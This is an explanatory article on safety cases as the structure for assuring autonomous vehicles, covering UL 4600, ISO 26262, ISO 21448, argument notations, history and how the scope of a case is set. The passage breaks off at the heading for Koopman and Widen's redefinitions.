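# Safety cases as the overall structure of safety assurance for autonomous systems, and how their scope is specified

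## What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write them, as do makers of military equipment and some medical devices. The usual reader is a regulator or customer who has to decide whether the system may go into service. Developers of driverless vehicles have more recently started writing them too. UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), known as UL 4600, places nearly everything else a developer has to show within the safety case.

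A safety case must include both evidence, such as test reports, and the reasoning for why that evidence should be enough, written down so that other people can challenge it. Most safety standards list the evidence a developer must produce without stating this reasoning.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

UL 4600 defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", which must amount to a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" for the safety of a system. The case covers safety only "for a given application in a given environment". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces this wording to Defence Standard 00-56, which sets safety requirements for British military contractors. The wording appears in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007) and remains in the current issue (2023).

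"Structured argument" means reasoning in explicit steps that a reader can inspect separately. Kelly (2011), who did much to develop the method at the University of York, stressed in lecture slides that evidence always comes with assumptions and unspoken judgements, which engineers need to state and argue for.

The "body of evidence" includes test results, analyses and inspection records. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence asked for evidence in proportion to the risk, the complexity of the system and the unfamiliarity of the circumstances. It also asked for diverse evidence, so that an error in one item would not invalidate the whole argument.

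"Compelling", "comprehensible" and "valid" are the vaguest part of the definition. Roughly, they mean that a sceptical reader should find the case persuasive, be able to follow it, and find that its conclusion follows from the support. John Rushby, a computer scientist who reviewed the whole field for NASA, complains in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015) that standards require these qualities without much guidance on how to judge them. "Valid" is also a slightly unfortunate choice, because a logically valid argument can have false premises and so fail to show that a vehicle is safe. Koopman and Widen would replace it with "sound", which in logic also requires true premises.

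Under the 2007 standard, a system can include people, procedures, facilities and software, so a safety case can cover either a signal or a way of running a railway.

A system can be called safe even though some risk remains. Under the British standard, the contractor must have reduced the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The remaining risk must also be tolerable. UL 4600 adopted the standard's definition of a safety case without this threshold. As Koopman and Widen point out, whoever writes a case under UL 4600 must define acceptable risk and then show that the system meets that definition. Readers of such a case should therefore check its definition of safety first, since the rest of the argument depends on it.

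Finally, the application and the environment limit what a safety case covers. A case for a helicopter carrying passengers over land in daylight does not support a claim that night flights over the sea are safe, even if the helicopter is identical.

The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) treats the safety case as the whole collection of safety information and arguments on a project, and the safety case report as its summary. Officials usually read the report, which describes the case at one moment. The contractor has to keep the case itself up to date.

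### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system, its makers or its use that the safety case presents as true. The Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* calls for a single unambiguous statement that is either true or false. For example, "the brakes stop the train within 800 metres" can be a claim, but "brake testing" cannot, because it is only a topic. Evidence supports the lowest claims directly. The argument explains why the evidence, or a set of narrower sub-claims, is enough to support the claim above it.

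*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) uses an insulin pump as an example. The pump's hazard log, a running list of conditions that could lead to harm, has three entries, and each produces a sub-claim. Hawkins does not specify the evidence for those sub-claims, so the evidence shown here only illustrates what a manufacturer might offer.

- Top claim: the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
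  - Sub-claim: the makers have adequately addressed the risk of hypoglycaemia (blood sugar below the safe minimum).
    - Evidence: bench tests of dose accuracy, and an analysis of faults that could release too much insulin.
  - Sub-claim: the makers have adequately addressed the risk of hyperglycaemia (blood sugar above the safe maximum).
    - Evidence: tests of the alarms for a blocked tube and an empty reservoir.
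  - Sub-claim: the makers have adequately addressed the risk of infection.
    - Evidence: laboratory results on the sterility of the tubing and needle.

The terms in the top claim need to be defined before anyone can support it. Hawkins ties "infusion pump" to a particular design document, "routine use" to the user's guide, and "adequately safe" to the British test of reasonable practicability. The case's author then picks a strategy, here to address each listed hazard in turn, and writes the sub-claims it requires. The author repeats these steps for each sub-claim until every claim is narrow enough for evidence to support it directly, which can take many layers in a real case.

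The argument in this example is that the three sub-claims show the pump is safe because the log is supposed to list all the hazards that matter. In Hawkins's example the log is incomplete. Experience with earlier pumps reveals allergic reactions to the materials, so the author has to add that hazard to the log and a fourth sub-claim to the tree. Without the fourth sub-claim, the top claim could have been false even if the original three were true.

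Some of the material in a safety case is therefore about the reasoning and only indirectly about the machine. The pump's makers might support the hazard log by showing that experienced staff compiled it and others reviewed it. Hawkins would keep these "confidence arguments" separate from the main argument about risk, because mixing the two makes cases long and rambling, and readers lose sight of the dangers. Rushby agrees that mixing them clutters the case, but would allow confidence arguments only where evidence directly supports a claim, not higher in the argument.

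"Tree" is itself a small simplification. One test report may support several claims, in which case the branches join again lower down.

### Why the conclusion stays uncertain

Safety arguments are mostly inductive, which means that true premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it, as they would in a deductive argument. This is partly for practical reasons, since nobody can test every path through even a moderately large program or know everything about the environment in which a system will run.

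Engineers have no agreed way to measure how strong an inductive argument is, so evaluating a case depends on judgement. Rushby is uncomfortable with this and proposes making every step from sub-claims to a claim deductive, leaving all the doubt at the lowest level of the argument, where people weigh evidence. For the insulin pump, that would mean adding a further sub-claim, "the log contains every hazard that matters", and defining "adequately safe" as having addressed all of those hazards. The top claim would then follow with certainty from the sub-claims. The doubt would remain, but it would attach to one visible statement, so a reviewer would know what to question. Rushby calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible.

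Hawkins and Rushby also disagree about the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1950s model of argument allows for exceptions and degrees of certainty. Hawkins treats that model as the foundation of every safety notation. Rushby thinks its influence is unfortunate because Toulmin had in mind disputes such as those in ethics, where people may not accept the same premises, and because Toulmin abandoned the separation between an argument's form and its subject.

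### Two ways to draw the argument

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) was developed at the University of York in the 1990s. Its first common standard was the GSN User Community WG's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 1)* (2011), and the third version is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A GSN diagram reads from the top down. Rectangles hold claims, called goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how a goal splits into smaller ones, and circles hold references to evidence, called solutions. Ovals marked A or J hold assumptions and justifications, and boxes with rounded ends hold context, such as the definition of a term. Solid arrowheads lead from a goal to its support, hollow ones lead to its context, and a small diamond under a goal means the author has not yet developed it. In an example from the standard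 that Rushby reproduces, the claim that a control system's hazards are under control splits into three: one hazard has been eliminated, a second has a probability below one in a million per year, and a third has a probability below one in a thousand per year. Formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design, supports the first claim. A fault tree, which works back from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it, supports the other two. GSN lets an author omit a strategy that seems obvious, but Rushby objects that readers may then infer different strategies.

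Adelard, a British safety consultancy, developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). Claims go in ellipses, arguments in rounded boxes and evidence in plain rectangles, with arrows pointing upwards from each item to what it supports. The content is much the same as in GSN, but a CAE argument box may carry a long written justification, whereas a GSN diagram is meant to convey the overall argument at a glance. CAE also provides standard building blocks for single steps in an argument. One splits a claim about an aircraft part into claims about each of its operating modes (in the air, on the ground and in transition between them) and requires the author to show that there are no other modes.

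### Where safety cases came from

British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for their designs in the 1950s, after the 1957 accident at the Windscale reactor, and legislation in 1965 required them to do so. These dates and those that follow come from Rushby. The broader principle came from a government committee under Lord Robens. In its 1972 report, the committee argued that those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulations should set goals rather than prescribe methods. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 was based on that report.

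In the same year an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people. The new Health and Safety Executive drafted rules that would have required hazardous sites to prepare something very like a safety case, but a dioxin release at Seveso in Italy happened before the rules could take effect. The European Community then drew on the British draft for a directive that required a "safety report" from such sites.

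The offshore oil industry still used an older system of work permits in 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The public inquiry, led by Lord Cullen, recommended goal-based safety cases, and the industry adopted them. Within a decade, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry had fallen by more than 75%. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from the drop alone how much was due to safety cases and how much to any other changes after the disaster.

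None of these documents had to contain an explicit argument. The idea of including one came from the nuclear industry in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design whose emergency shutdown relied on computers. Engineers had no good way to cover the computers in a narrative account of the plant, so they began to write out why the evidence showed that the safety goals were met. The resulting safety cases were still hard to follow. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, who helped develop GSN, reported in 1995 that they regularly had to annotate industrial safety cases to find the argument. GSN's diagrams were a response to this problem.

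From there the structured form spread to defence, railway signalling and software in many fields. American regulators came to require a safety case for infusion pumps, the device in Hawkins's example. Many engineers now use the broader term "assurance case", which also covers the same kind of argument about security or any other critical property.

### Systems without a driver

UL's *Intent and key principles* describes autonomous products as ones that perform safely and as intended without human intervention, based on their current state and what they sense around them. The standard example is a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, as opposed to a car that steers itself while a person watches the road as a safeguard.

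Every such vehicle has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for. For example, the domain might be the streets of a single city, below 40 miles per hour and without snow. In a safety case, the operational design domain specifies the "given environment" in the definition.

With older machines, the operator had to keep the system inside that environment, as when a pilot declines to take off into a storm. An autonomous vehicle has to do this itself. It must refuse a trip that would take it outside its limits, and respond reasonably when conditions unexpectedly exceed them, for instance when a downpour arrives on a day with a sunny forecast. It is harder for the vehicle to notice when it is outside its limits. Koopman and Widen give the example of a vision system trained on too few images of people in yellow clothing.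 It may fail to recognize a road worker in yellow as a person, and so would have no sign that anything was wrong.

Earlier vehicle standards also relied on the driver in a more technical way. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in cars, rates each hazard by the severity of the possible harm, how often the dangerous situation arises, and "controllability", which is how readily the driver or others could still avert the harm. A higher rating requires the maker to take more care. A fault that an alert driver could easily correct gets a lower rating, but there is no basis for lowering it when the car has no driver. The standard's notion of a safety case is also narrower, covering only harm from malfunctions. It implicitly assumes that a car that does exactly what its designers intended is safe. A companion standard, ISO 21448, extends the analysis to gaps in the specification and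 the limits of sensors, but it still assumes that developers can find enough of the problems before release.

Koopman and Widen list four jobs that engineers used to leave to the driver: handling unforeseen situations, staying within operating limits, cooperating with other road users, and obeying legal and ethical constraints. Cooperation with other road users is easy to underrate. San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. In many robotaxi problems of this kind, the vehicle stops because it cannot determine what to do, which lowers the risk of a crash but can block a fire engine. No one definitively showed that any of the 74 incidents injured a person, and Koopman and Widen concede that human drivers make all of these mistakes too. They argue that such events belong within the scope of safety whoever is driving.

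Koopman and Widen conclude that the definition should change. Their version drops the phrase "given environment" and requires an argument that the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints wherever it is. The old wording arguably already allows for this, since a safety case can include a claim about what the vehicle does when it leaves its operational design domain. Koopman and Widen answer that companies intent on complying cheaply will choose whichever reading of a definition costs them least. UL 4600 has kept the British wording and relies on long lists of topics to make safety case authors think about the edges of the environment.

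## The safety case as the container for a whole standard

ISO 26262 and UL 4600 both require a safety case. In ISO 26262, it is one of many deliverables and compiles the work products of a prescribed life cycle. In UL 4600, it contains nearly all the material that safety assurance requires, and the standard consists mostly of criteria for judging it.

### One deliverable among many

ISO 26262 covers a vehicle's electronics from concept to decommissioning. Its reference process is the V-model, in which engineers specify the system in increasing detail down one side of the V, then test larger and larger assemblies up the other. They produce "work products" such as plans, analyses and test reports. In the part of the standard on management, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), one of the thirteen subclauses on running a project deals with the safety case, in a page at most. Others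 cover roles, planning, audits and release for production.

Engineers have disagreed about whether this safety case needs an argument. In *Safety Case Standards and Experience* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety specialists, René Senden said that the standard prescribes the work products in so much detail that together they are the safety case. Patrick Graydon of Mälardalen University replied that the clause does refer to compiling work products, but that the standard defines a safety case as an "argument" that the safety requirements are complete and that the evidence satisfies them. A team without an argument therefore doesn't conform. Graydon's reading of the text seems to be right.

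ISO 21448, the companion standard, offers examples of structured arguments, according to Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*.

In practice, the safety argument often goes unwritten. Birch, Rivett and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment*, point out that every system built to ISO 26262 shares the same argument, which is only implicit in the standard. The argument has four levels. At the top, a safety goal for the vehicle prevents or limits each hazardous event. Below it are requirements on the vehicle's systems, then on the electronics, and finally on individual hardware and software components, with each level achieving the one above. The standard prescribes evidence for each level. Birch and colleagues see little value in merely writing out this shared structure. They want engineers to explain why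 each step holds for the particular product.

Their example is an electric car that accelerates by itself while manoeuvring slowly among pedestrians. The safety goal is that acceleration must not exceed what the driver asked for by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. The limit is 1.5 because below it the driver can still stop the car before it hits anyone, but a team could meet the goal and file every test report without recording that reason. Birch and colleagues report that companies don't often document how their evidence fits together, so the assessor has to infer it. In a car without a driver, the reason for the limit would no longer hold, even though every test report would look the same.

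### Turning the arrangement round

In 2019 Koopman, Ferrell, Fratrik and Wagner proposed a standard that would set "scope requirements for an overarching safety case". They considered fully autonomous vehicles a problem for traditional software safety standards in both content and approach. They also thought the safety case and the standard would have to change as the technology developed and experience accumulated, so they called for feedback paths to both. They wanted an external assessment process to capture lessons and provide transparency. Wagner and Carlan credit the proposal with another argument for safety cases, that they leave developers free to use new techniques before any standard or accepted practice covers them.

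The proposal became the basis of UL 4600's first draft. UL 4600 requires a few specific work products, such as a hazard log, but no overall design process. Developers don't have to use the V-model or do the work in the order of the clauses, and any reasonable way of listing hazards can be acceptable. An engineer can use ISO 26262 to plan the next stage of a project, whereas UL 4600 is mainly useful for judging whether the finished safety case is good enough.

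Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) complain in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that UL 4600 contains neither a process nor requirements for constructing the argument. They propose their own layout, which they developed with engineers at the truck maker MAN and the testing company TÜV SÜD. It has separate branches for the vehicle and for the organisation's processes, plus one that explains the developer's terms and concepts to outsiders and another on how the authors dealt with uncertainty in the argument itself.

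Making the safety case the container also changes how a developer assesses overall risk. Koopman and Widen explain that car makers following ISO 26262 usually deem a vehicle safe once they have shown that no individual hazard poses an unreasonable risk. UL 4600 defines safety for the whole "item", which is the vehicle plus everything else its safety depends on, and highly recommends summing the risks. Summing matters because a hundred individually tolerable hazards may add up to an intolerable risk.

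### From a talk to a published standard

UL 4600 grew out of an event that UL held on 26 April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Mike Wagner, chief executive of the safety company Edge Case Research, spoke there about developing autonomous vehicles. Afterwards Deborah Prince, a standards manager at UL, began discussing a possible standard with him, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. Koopman, Edge Case Research's chief technology officer, became the lead technical contributor.

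Uber's self-driving division was already working on safety cases and published its own framework in July 2019 for anyone to use. The division's head of safety, Nat Beuse, was among the first to join the panel that would vote on UL 4600. UL released a draft for review that October. The voting version, UL (2019), dates from 13 December and is nearly identical to the first edition.

The panel had 31 members, from organisations including Nissan, Intel, Argo AI, Liberty Mutual Insurance, the US Department of Transportation and the Center for Auto Safety. They approved the text after receiving hundreds of comments, and UL published the 281-page standard on 1 April 2020. Most of it lists topics for developers to consider, called prompt elements. In its announcement, UL (2020) warned that the standard sets no pass/fail criteria for safety. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that they were "standardizing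 the safety case" rather than the product.

The published standard is weaker than the 2019 proposal in one respect. It requires an independent assessor, but the assessor may work for the developer, and the developer need not tell anyone the outcome of the assessment. Second and third editions followed in March 2022 and March 2023.

### How another standard enters the case

UL 4600 allows developers to conform to ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and similar standards but does not require it. The third edition, UL (2023), even allows a team to use different functional safety standards for different subsystems. Conformance to any of these standards supports a sub-claim somewhere in the middle of the tree, and linking it to that sub-claim takes four steps.

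1. The developer chooses a standard and explains the choice. Loba and colleagues note that there is no agreed list of standards for automated vehicles, and that new and sometimes competing documents appear frequently.
2. The developer shows that the standard is suitable. Koopman, Kane and Black, in *Pitfall* (2019), require a match in domain, scope and level of integrity, meaning how much rigour the standard demands. For a public standard, the evidence can include expert consensus, public scrutiny, its historical effectiveness and revisions made after accidents. A company's private standard lacks the public scrutiny at least, so the company might instead map it to a public one.
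3. The developer shows that the team followed the standard, using the work products and an independent assessment of conformance.
4. The developer identifies what the standard leaves uncovered and supports those points with other sub-claims.

A team under deadline pressure could easily do only the third step, since it produces the most documentation. Some techniques also look like evidence of safety but are not. Koopman, Kane and Black mention AUTOSAR, a common software framework for cars, whose use has "essentially no predictive power" for the system's safety.

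The order in which the argument introduces the standards also matters. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) starts with claims about avoiding harm to people and introduces the concept of risk, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 only lower in the argument. This order makes safety case authors less likely to let the scope of a familiar standard determine the scope of the case.

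#### A failed brake controller

Suppose that a robotaxi's brake controller, the computer that turns a braking command into force at the wheels, fails as the car approaches a crossing. ISO 26262 has a well-established way of dealing with such a malfunction. Engineers rate the hazardous event, and because the car has no driver they cannot assume that somebody will pull a handbrake. They set a safety goal, for instance that the car can still stop within a certain distance after any single fault in the controller. They add a second controller that takes over, then deliberately disable the first one in tests and measure the result. The relevant part of the safety case might look like this:

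- Sub-claim: a failure of the brake controller does not pose an unacceptable risk.
  - Sub-claim: the developer followed ISO 26262 in designing and testing the brake electronics.
    - Evidence: the hazard analysis, reports of the tests with a disabled controller, and an independent assessor's report.
  - Sub-claim: ISO 26262 is suitable for this kind of fault.
    - Evidence: the scope of the standard, which covers malfunctions of electronics in series-production vehicles, and its record in the industry.
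  - Sub-claim: the car reaches a safe state after the second controller takes over.
    - Evidence: trials of emergency stops in the robotaxi's operational design domain.

The sub-claim about reaching a safe state covers work that a driver used to do. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest a way to measure it. A fallback has to bring the car to a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval, which is roughly the time between a fault and the dangerous event it could cause. They grade each fallback from T0, a seamless transfer to a fully redundant system, to T3, no achievable fallback. Engineers assign one grade from the design and another from test evidence under stated conditions, and subtract:

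ΔT = T(achievable) − T(designed)

Suppose the design merits a T1, but the tests support only a T2 on streets with no free kerb. ΔT is then 1, and the developer has to qualify the claim, test further or exclude those streets. If ΔT is 2 or more, the claim is invalid for those conditions unless the design or the operational design domain changes. The grades show how a backup that works on the test track can be inadequate on the road, but they are only a proposal, and their thresholds would still need calibrating for each type of vehicle and environment.

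#### A pedestrian missed by a working sensor

Suppose the brakes and the camera work, but low sun washes out the image and the software fails to detect a pedestrian. Nothing has malfunctioned, so conforming to ISO 26262 does not support any claim about this danger.

ISO 21448 does apply. Under this standard, the camera's trouble with glare would be a performance insufficiency, and the low sun would be a triggering condition, a circumstance in which that limitation leads to hazardous behaviour. If the developer had never specified how the car should behave in glare, the problem would be an insufficiency of specification.

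Following ISO 21448, Loba and colleagues separate known from unknown scenarios. For known hazardous ones, such as low sun at a crossing, engineers estimate the risk, set a tolerable level and add safety measures, such as a radar or slower driving in glare, until the risk is low enough. For unknown scenarios, the developer needs enough confidence that the remaining risk will not exceed the overall limits. Wagner and Carlan would also draw a fault tree that leads from triggering conditions to a collision with a pedestrian, with an expected frequency for each cause. Developers can later compare these frequencies with what happens on the road.

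In the safety case, conformance to ISO 21448 supports the sub-claim that the developer searched properly for such limitations. It is weaker evidence that the search found enough of them. Koopman and Widen describe an accident in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the pedestrian and pulled over, dragging the person underneath. The company portrayed this as an unforeseeable freak event. An argument that ended with "the car detects pedestrians and brakes for them" would not have covered the dragging, so the case also needs a sub-claim about what the car does after a collision.

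The brake fault and the missed pedestrian can also interact. If the backup brakes need more distance to stop the car, a camera that spots pedestrians early enough for the main brakes may spot them too late for the backup. The brake team could conform to ISO 26262 and the camera team to ISO 21448 without either noticing the problem. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262 has no explicit requirement to examine how the risks from unrelated hazards affect each other. In a shared safety case, the stopping distance is a result in one branch and an assumption in another, so a reviewer can compare the two.

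### Other possible containers

A life-cycle process like that of ISO 26262 could also provide the overall structure for a safety programme. It gives engineers much clearer instructions than a safety case does, and they have years of experience with it. But a team can complete every activity without explaining why the results show that the vehicle is safe. Loba and colleagues argue that merely consolidating evidence from the life cycle is no longer enough for releasing automated vehicles. Developers cannot fully specify what will happen on a public road, so their requirements have gaps, and so do the tests based on them.

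A catalogue of tests would be easier to enforce, because outsiders can repeat a test and see whether the vehicle passes. The American Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards work roughly like this. Koopman and Widen consider them necessary but not sufficient, partly because they mainly concern conventional safety features rather than automated driving. Even if the tests were written for automated driving, a vehicle that passed would be free only of the bugs that the tests can find, as Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) put it, and the remaining bugs may appear in situations that differ very subtly from the tests. Our camera might pass every pedestrian test on an overcast day and still miss a pedestrian in different light.

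A safety management system is an organisation's standing procedures, roles and responsibilities for controlling risk. It covers things that vehicle tests miss. For example, it can ensure that mechanics inspect the brakes and that staff investigate near misses, and it continues after the vehicle goes into service. Process audits can confirm that these controls are in place, but an operator could follow every procedure and still run cars that fail to detect pedestrians in low sun. Wagner and Carlan object that audits measure an operation's inputs, not its outputs, so they also demand data on how the vehicle behaves.

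All of these can go inside a safety case. Wagner and Carlan describe a 2023 framework by Wishart and colleagues whose three main branches are a safety management system, design methods and scenario-based tests. Their own framework is an argument that the organisation is trustworthy, that its engineers designed the vehicle well and that it operates safely. It combines ISO 26262, ISO 21448, an American military standard for system safety and the aviation regulator's guidance on safety management under one top claim. They published the first nine levels of the argument, but not the templates for the work products. Both worked at Edge Case Research, which sells help with safety cases, so they had a commercial interest in the approach. Still, the framework is reasonable evidence that the standards can fit into one argument, though not that the resulting vehicles are safer.

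A weakness of the safety case as a container is that it depends on other sources for most of its technical content. Beuse told Mobility Engineering that nobody can "pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it". Developers also have to work through government rules and more prescriptive guidance from bodies such as SAE International and ISO.

### Does an umbrella duplicate what lies under it?

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) found that topics relevant to autonomous vehicles, possibly including risk management, often had duplicate standards that might not agree with each other. It recommended keeping such duplication to a minimum. This was a general concern, but it gave engineers reason to worry about a new umbrella standard, which could easily duplicate existing ones because it touches on everything.

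Koopman replies in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that UL 4600 is "not redundant", because it is a framework that other standards fit into. He expects most teams to use ISO 26262 or the American military standard MIL-STD-882 inside it. The framework is there to ensure that their use of those standards contributes to the safety of the whole system. The third edition's scope supports him, since it disclaims any implied redefinition of existing standards that are acceptable for the case at hand.

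The brake example supports this fairly well. UL 4600 also requires the brake team to explain why ISO 26262 was suitable and what happens after the backup takes over, which the team's existing reports may not cover. The team doesn't have to repeat its fault tests, and it can use the same hazard analysis for both standards.

Fitting the standards together still takes work. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) notes that UL 4600 maps only to some ISO 26262 clauses on change management and hardware development. Harm in ISO 26262 means physical injury or damage to people, whereas a loss in UL 4600 can also be damage to property or the environment, or injury to an animal. A developer therefore can't reuse the conclusion of an ISO 26262 analysis in the safety case without checking for losses outside the scope of that analysis.

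Koopman's reply also works best if only one standard serves as the umbrella. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) presents ISO 5083 as a framework for assuring automated driving that complements UL 4600. A developer who adopts both will have to decide which one sets the outline of the safety case.

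## What the case must cover

Whichever standard sets the outline of a safety case, the developer must decide which equipment, organisations, driving conditions and stages of the vehicle's life it covers, and whose losses count. The case contains no claims or evidence about dangers outside this scope, so it can be sound within its scope even if the vehicle is dangerous.

### Why UL 4600 covers an "item"

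A robotaxi's safety can depend on things other than the car itself, such as maps, mobile networks and the staff who answer its requests for help. UL therefore applies the safety case to an "item", not only to a vehicle. A route planner on a remote server belongs to the item if it helps to control the vehicle. Several trucks in a convoy can also form one item, as long as this doesn't make any of them less safe.

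A blackout in San Francisco showed how much can depend on these services. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city, and more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told a public hearing that a surge in requests for remote assistance had slowed its responses, including on its hotline for first responders. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. If staffing was similar in December, each agent had over 20 stalled cars to handle. A safety case that covered only the cars would have missed this shortage of agents.

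MISRA goes further and treats personal transport as a service with three parties: the vehicle, the people in it, and the road network with its supporting services, from traffic lights to school crossing wardens. Each party gets its own claim. Even if all three claims hold, the service could still cause harm, because one party may have relied on a false assumption about another's work. No organisation is responsible for checking these assumptions, and MISRA doesn't expect that to change. It recommends that each organisation document its significant assumptions about the others. A robotaxi company, for example, would document its assumption that the traffic lights have power. The blackout is a reason to add a claim about what the cars do when they don't.

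### Driving conditions and the life cycle

The scope of UL 4600 includes disorderly environments. UL's examples include a farm field used as an overflow car park, with cows and hay bales in it, and a fire scene where hoses cross the road and injured people hail robotaxis to get to hospital. The developer may exclude such situations from the operational design domain, but must then argue that the exclusion doesn't itself create an unacceptable risk.

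A developer who excludes snow must still cover the case where it starts to snow during a trip. In UL's example, the developer argues that the car can end the trip by stopping in its lane, and offers evidence that snow is rare enough in the city where it operates for the added risk of occasional stops to be acceptable. These two claims replace the harder claim that the car drives safely in snow. Similarly, a developer who uses maps to keep the car off unpaved roads must still cover repaving projects, where a normal road temporarily has no markings but still carries traffic.

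The life cycle starts with collecting data to design the vehicle and train its software, and continues through testing, operation, maintenance and updates until the vehicle is retired. UL also includes changes in the world around the vehicle, such as new types of objects on the road. If a new kind of scooter becomes popular, a claim about detecting other road users could become false without any change to the vehicle.

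### People and kinds of loss

People can cause danger as well as suffer from it. UL lists passengers, pedestrians, cargo handlers, maintenance workers and inspectors among those whose accidental or malicious acts and omissions the case must consider. People can also reduce risk, for instance when a mechanic notices a loose sensor.

Like ISO 26262, MISRA covers only harm to people, not the wider range of losses in UL 4600, though it notes that a developer could extend the argument to financial or reputational loss. A narrower scope makes the case shorter and losses easier to compare, but leaves out some accidents that most people would call unsafe, such as a truck spilling chemicals into a river.

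Who bears the losses can also matter. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. The Tenderloin is also among the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, which partly explains the high count. Still, a safety case that only totals the incidents would not show this pattern.

### What UL 4600 leaves out

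The largest exclusion is the performance of human drivers. UL's example is a car designed to give a qualified driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control. UL 4600 covers a fault that shortens the warning or disables the driver's brake pedal. It does not cover whether ten seconds is long enough, whether the person has a licence, or how safely they drive afterwards. For remote driving, it covers how the vehicle responds to commands, but not whether having a remote driver is safe.

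Staff in other roles are partly in scope. The safety case must identify what they contribute to safety, but UL 4600 gives no details on how to make sure they do it well. This gap can matter. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports a preliminary finding by federal investigators that a Waymo car illegally passed an Austin school bus in January because a remote agent had wrongly told the car it could.

UL 4600 requires an information security plan and lists some security issues specific to autonomous vehicles, but leaves the rest to other standards. Its scope still includes physical attacks on sensors and foreseeable misuse, but excludes battery safety, seat belts, airbags, and legal and ethical questions. It sets no pass/fail criteria, acceptable levels of risk, or requirements for deciding ethically when to release a product.

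A safety case may still have to cover the topics that the standard excludes. UL asks developers to refer to these topics wherever they are relevant, but offers no detailed criteria for them. For example, a robotaxi isn't safe if its battery catches fire, so its case needs a claim about the battery, supported by some other standard. UL describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. Readers of a case that conforms to UL 4600 should therefore examine the excluded topics closely, because the standard provides the least guidance on them.

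### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

UL 4600 lets the developer choose an acceptable level of risk. Other standards formally place this decision elsewhere. In the American military standard MIL-STD-882E, a designated authority accepts the risk. ISO 26262 bases acceptability on "valid societal moral concepts" but does not specify who interprets them.

UL's restraint is defensible, since a private standards panel has no obvious right to decide how many road deaths a society should tolerate. But the developer has no better claim to that right, and has a commercial interest in a lenient target. UL 4600 guards against this by requiring the developer to write the target down, which helps only if someone with the power to object can read it.

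Many developers would choose "no more dangerous than a human driver", known as positive risk balance, as their safety criterion. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) consider this necessary but show that it is hard to measure. Pennsylvania's death rate per mile is about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest, so a fair comparison has to match the roads, the weather and many other conditions. It should also match the vehicles' equipment. A new robotaxi might be safer than the average car only because it has automatic emergency braking, even though its computer drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle.

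Deaths are also too rare to settle the matter quickly. Americans drive about 74 million miles per death, and when Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each. Fleets have since grown. Waymo says it drastically reduces crashes with injuries, and data on those accumulate much faster.

#### Adding up the risks

In the simplest version of the sum that UL 4600 recommends, if hazard *i* causes a loss of severity *s* with probability *p* in each mile, then

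R(item) = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

Suppose a robotaxi has 200 hazards, each of which would kill one person per billion miles. Together they would kill one person per five million miles, about 15 times human drivers' rate of one death per 74 million miles. Each hazard would still look negligible if it were compared with that rate on its own.

The sum is also useful when a safety measure moves risk from one place to another, as when a car stops in an uncertain situation and blocks the road. Only an analysis that includes both effects can show whether the measure is worthwhile. But adding different kinds of loss requires a common scale. UL considers comparing their severity an ethical issue and leaves it out of the standard, so the developer also has to decide how much property damage is as bad as a given injury.

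Koopman and Widen imagine a fleet that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, and they doubt that the public would accept it. They therefore treat the comparison with human drivers as one of six criteria. The other five are avoiding a transfer of risk to vulnerable groups, avoiding negligent driving, following industry standards, meeting regulators' requirements for individual behaviours, and addressing ethical and equity concerns.

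### Koopman and Widen's replacement definitions

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* turns this criticism of net risk into new definitions of the basic terms.

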